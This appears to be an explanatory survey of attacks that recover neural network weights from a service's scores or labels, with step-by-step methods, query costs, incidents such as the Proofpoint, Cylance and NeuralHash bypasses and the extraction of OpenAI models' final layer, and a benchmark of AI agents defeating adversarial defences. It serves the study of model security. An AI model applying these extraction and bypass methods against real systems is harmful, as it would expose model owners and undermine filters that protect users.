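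### Recovering a deep network from its kinks

Many deep networks are piecewise linear. A ReLU unit, the most common kind, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network's score changes linearly with the input. When a unit switches, the slope changes, and the point where it switches depends on that unit's weights.

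Consider a network with one hidden unit that returns

f(x) = 2 × max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10) + x₁.

An attacker who holds x₂ at 1 and varies x₁ measures a slope of 1 in f near x₁ = 1 and a slope of 7 near x₁ = 3. When extended, the two lines meet at x₁ = 2, where the hidden unit switches on. The full gradient is (1, 0) on one side of this kink and (7, 8) on the other. The difference, (6, 8), points in the direction (3, 4), so the attacker knows the unit's weights except for their overall scale and sign.

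The attacker doesn't need the overall size of a unit's weights, because doubling the weights going into the unit and halving the weight coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Finding their overall sign, which does matter, takes further evidence, because max(0, z) equals z + max(0, −z), so a kink looks the same whichever side the unit is active on. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and repeat the process on the second.

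Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this idea in 2020 to recover a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computation. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) reports that their attack was 220 times as accurate as an earlier one and used a hundredth of the queries. But the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of units, and the method worked on at most three layers. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported recovering a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. Liu and colleagues point out that this experiment assumed the attacker already knew every weight except for its sign.

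Liu and colleagues carried out the whole attack on networks with eight hidden layers of only eight units each. On a CIFAR-10 network of about 25,000 parameters, it took roughly 930 million queries and 20 hours. They recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but the missing weights affected the output for 27% of inputs. Nearly all the weights in such a network are in its first layer, so the overall percentage can be high even when weights in deeper layers are missing. With 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

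### Recovery from labels alone

If the service returns only labels, the attacker can't see the kinks in the scores, but the decision boundary bends where it crosses one. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, describe an attack that uses these bends:

1. The attacker finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search between two inputs with different labels.
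2. The attacker moves along the boundary until it bends, and measures its direction on both sides of the bend.
3. The attacker collects many bends and groups those that come from the same unit. Together they give the unit's weights, apart from the sign.
4. The attacker compares those weights with the boundary's two directions at each bend. The unit affects the boundary only where it is active, so the match tends to be stronger on that side. About 50 bends are usually enough to determine the sign.
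5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 for the next layer.

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues had introduced an earlier method for finding the signs, which had to walk along the boundary again and needed between 100 and 1,000 bends per unit. In their tests on trained networks, they used the networks' internal values to carry out some of the steps. They later ran the complete attack from labels alone, but on an artificial network with specially arranged weights. Ito and colleagues believe they are the first to do this on trained deep networks.

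Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, grouped 2,000 bends in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier method. They used the faster method to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights across the whole image, so bends from different places all help to reveal that grid.

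The table compares the largest complete or partial recoveries in these studies that used only the service's answers.

| Attack | Feedback | Target | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | Scores | Shallow network, 100,000 parameters | 3 million |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Scores | Eight hidden layers of 8 units, about 25,000 parameters | 930 million |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | Two convolutional layers, about 2,550 weights | 2.1 billion |
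| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | Four hidden layers of 16 units, about 13,500 parameters | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | Six hidden layers of 16 units, about 14,100 parameters | 106 billion |

Ito and colleagues' copies gave the same label as the original on 98.5% to 100% of random-noise inputs. The attack skipped units that were active on at most 1% of such inputs, and some of those units might be active more often on real images.

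At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute, 5.3 billion queries would take more than five years, and 106 billion would take more than a century. At $1 per 1,000 queries, the smaller number would cost $5.3 million and the larger $106 million. The attacks also assume that the service accepts any numbers as input and calculates with high precision. An image service that takes only ordinary picture files, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, wouldn't allow the tiny input changes needed to measure a bend.

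A single unit can block the attack. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that a unit that is always active produces no bend, and that leaving it out makes the copy wrong. Waiting for an almost always active unit to switch off takes exponentially longer in deeper layers. They got around this by working out the unit's weights from bends in later layers.

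Hiding the architecture adds little protection once such an attack works. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) inferred the architecture of convolutional networks from the recovered weights. For example, if a unit's weights are nonzero only on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the layer uses a filter of that size. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested, with few extra queries.

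### A copy good enough to attack

An attacker who only wants perturbations has no reason to make billions of queries to recover the exact weights. Label-only attacks can take just a few hundred queries per image, and a rough substitute model may be enough.

Choosing queries carefully reduces the number needed to train a copy. In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) started with a small set of records and altered them at random. From these they selected the records about which the current copy was least certain, then narrowed the selection to a varied group close to records on which the copy and the hidden model disagreed. They sent only those to the service and retrained the copy on the labels. They wanted to find out whether a given record had been in the hidden model's training data, and judged this by the record's distance from the copy's decision boundary. Training the copy took about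 as many queries as a direct attack would use on 1% of the training records. They could then test as many records as they liked on the copy, with accuracy close to that of attacking the original. The hidden models were small, and the researchers had deliberately overfitted them, which makes training records easier to recognise.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, measured the difference between an exact copy of a model and a useful one. They studied attackers who have the device that runs the model and record its power consumption. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how the power consumption would vary from input to input, then keeps the value whose prediction best fits the recordings. All the recordings were simulated, at first without noise.

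A copy of a small CIFAR-10 network made from 5,000 recordings was as accurate as the original. Perturbations of 5 brightness levels computed on the copy fooled the original about as often as ones computed with full access to it, and more often than ones computed on an ordinary substitute. Recovering the weights exactly could take more than 150,000 recordings, because the network rounds its calculations to 16 bits and two neighbouring values of a weight often give the same result. The same rounding tends to erase the copy's small errors in later steps, which makes them harmless.

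Recovering only part of a network was also useful. When Qaiss and colleagues could extract only the first few layers, they kept those and trained the rest on ordinary labelled images. With more layers extracted, they needed less training data and the perturbations transferred better.

A copy can be inaccurate even when it is made using information from inside the model. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined weight recovery with training on labels, and used gradients and other internal values that a real outsider wouldn't have. On small artificial networks, their copies agreed with the original on 99% or more of inputs in most runs, but on two CIFAR-10 networks, agreement was only 56% and 58%. Those copies might still help an attacker, since perturbations made on an inaccurate substitute can transfer to the original, but the paper didn't test perturbations.

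### How secrets came out of deployed products

The best-known failures in commercial products did not require anyone to recover a network's weights from billions of queries.

Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed, where recipients could read them. In 2019 two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, collected these scores and used them to train their own copy of the classifier, even though Proofpoint had kept its weights private. From the copy, they learned which words improved a message's score. According to CVE-2019-20634, the flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue, attackers could use this knowledge to write malicious emails that the filter would rate favourably. Removing the scores from the headers would stop further collection but would not affect existing copies.

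Cylance sold a malware detector that ran on customers' computers, so anyone with a licence could reverse-engineer it. In July 2019 researchers at Skylight, an Australian security company, reported that the product was less likely to flag files that resembled certain trusted programs. They appended strings from a popular video game to malicious files. The files still worked, and the detector accepted close to 90% of the 384 they tried. Cylance issued a fix but disputed that the bypass was universal, saying that it affected one component in certain circumstances. The researchers had found a shortcut that the company had added around its neural network, so they didn't need a gradient.

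Apple's NeuralHash is a network that turns an image into a short code, designed so that slightly altered versions of a picture get the same code. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would use it to check photos bound for its cloud storage against known images of child abuse. Less than two weeks later, a developer published instructions for extracting the network from files already on Apple's devices. Within hours, a researcher used it to produce two unrelated images with the same code. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second check, on its own servers, would catch false matches. That check also relied on concealment, since it used a different network that outsiders couldn't examine. Apple postponed the system the following month and abandoned it in 2022.

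Language models assign a score to every possible next word. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20 by solving equations based on these scores. The rest of each model remained secret. OpenAI and Google later restricted what their services returned.

These cases don't show how often secrecy fails. Researchers publish successful extractions, but companies have little reason to announce that a model has stayed hidden, and criminals have good reason not to reveal that they stole one. A lack of published leaks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

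Failed attacks are somewhat better evidence that a model can stay hidden. When Qaiss and colleagues added a realistic amount of noise to their simulated power recordings, they recovered only 34% of the weights in the first layer of an image network and under 2% of those in the second, even with more than 12 million recordings. Without noise, they still couldn't recover ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, using 200,000 recordings and more than $5,000 of computation. A model on a well-protected chip may therefore be safe from this kind of attack for now. Resistance to this attack would not have helped Apple, whose network was stored in ordinary system files.

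### The cost of expert labour

Some systems stay secret only because few people have the skill and patience to attack them. If software can carry out the attacks, that protection weakens even when the operator reveals nothing more.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can defeat published defences without human help. It includes 51 working implementations of image-classifier defences, selected from more than 600,000 research papers, and 24 simplified versions from a course for people learning to attack such defences. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must perturb the images within the usual perturbation limits. An attack succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

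General-purpose coding agents of the time defeated none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that follows the steps a human expert would take. The table shows how many of the 51 research defences it got through at each step when running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested.

| Step | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image | 31 |
| Calculate gradients through it | 22 |
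| Make a one-step gradient attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

The final success rate was about 21%. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defeated 18 of the 24 course exercises but no more than 9 of the research defences. Much of the difference came from untidy or outdated code. No model defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have, a problem unrelated to how robust the defences are.

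These scores date from March 2025, and AI models have become much better at programming since then, so 21% is too low an estimate for current agents. Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, not counting the computer that ran the attacks. At the higher price, a 21% success rate would mean about $18 for each defence defeated.

The agents had the complete source code, so the test doesn't measure how well they could attack a service from outside. Their position was closer to that of someone who has obtained the software, as the researchers did with Cylance. AI tools also help with attacks that start from queries. Ito and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex to help write, debug and review the code for their label-only extraction, though they developed the ideas themselves. Such tools reduce the labour an attack takes, but the attack still has to send billions of queries.
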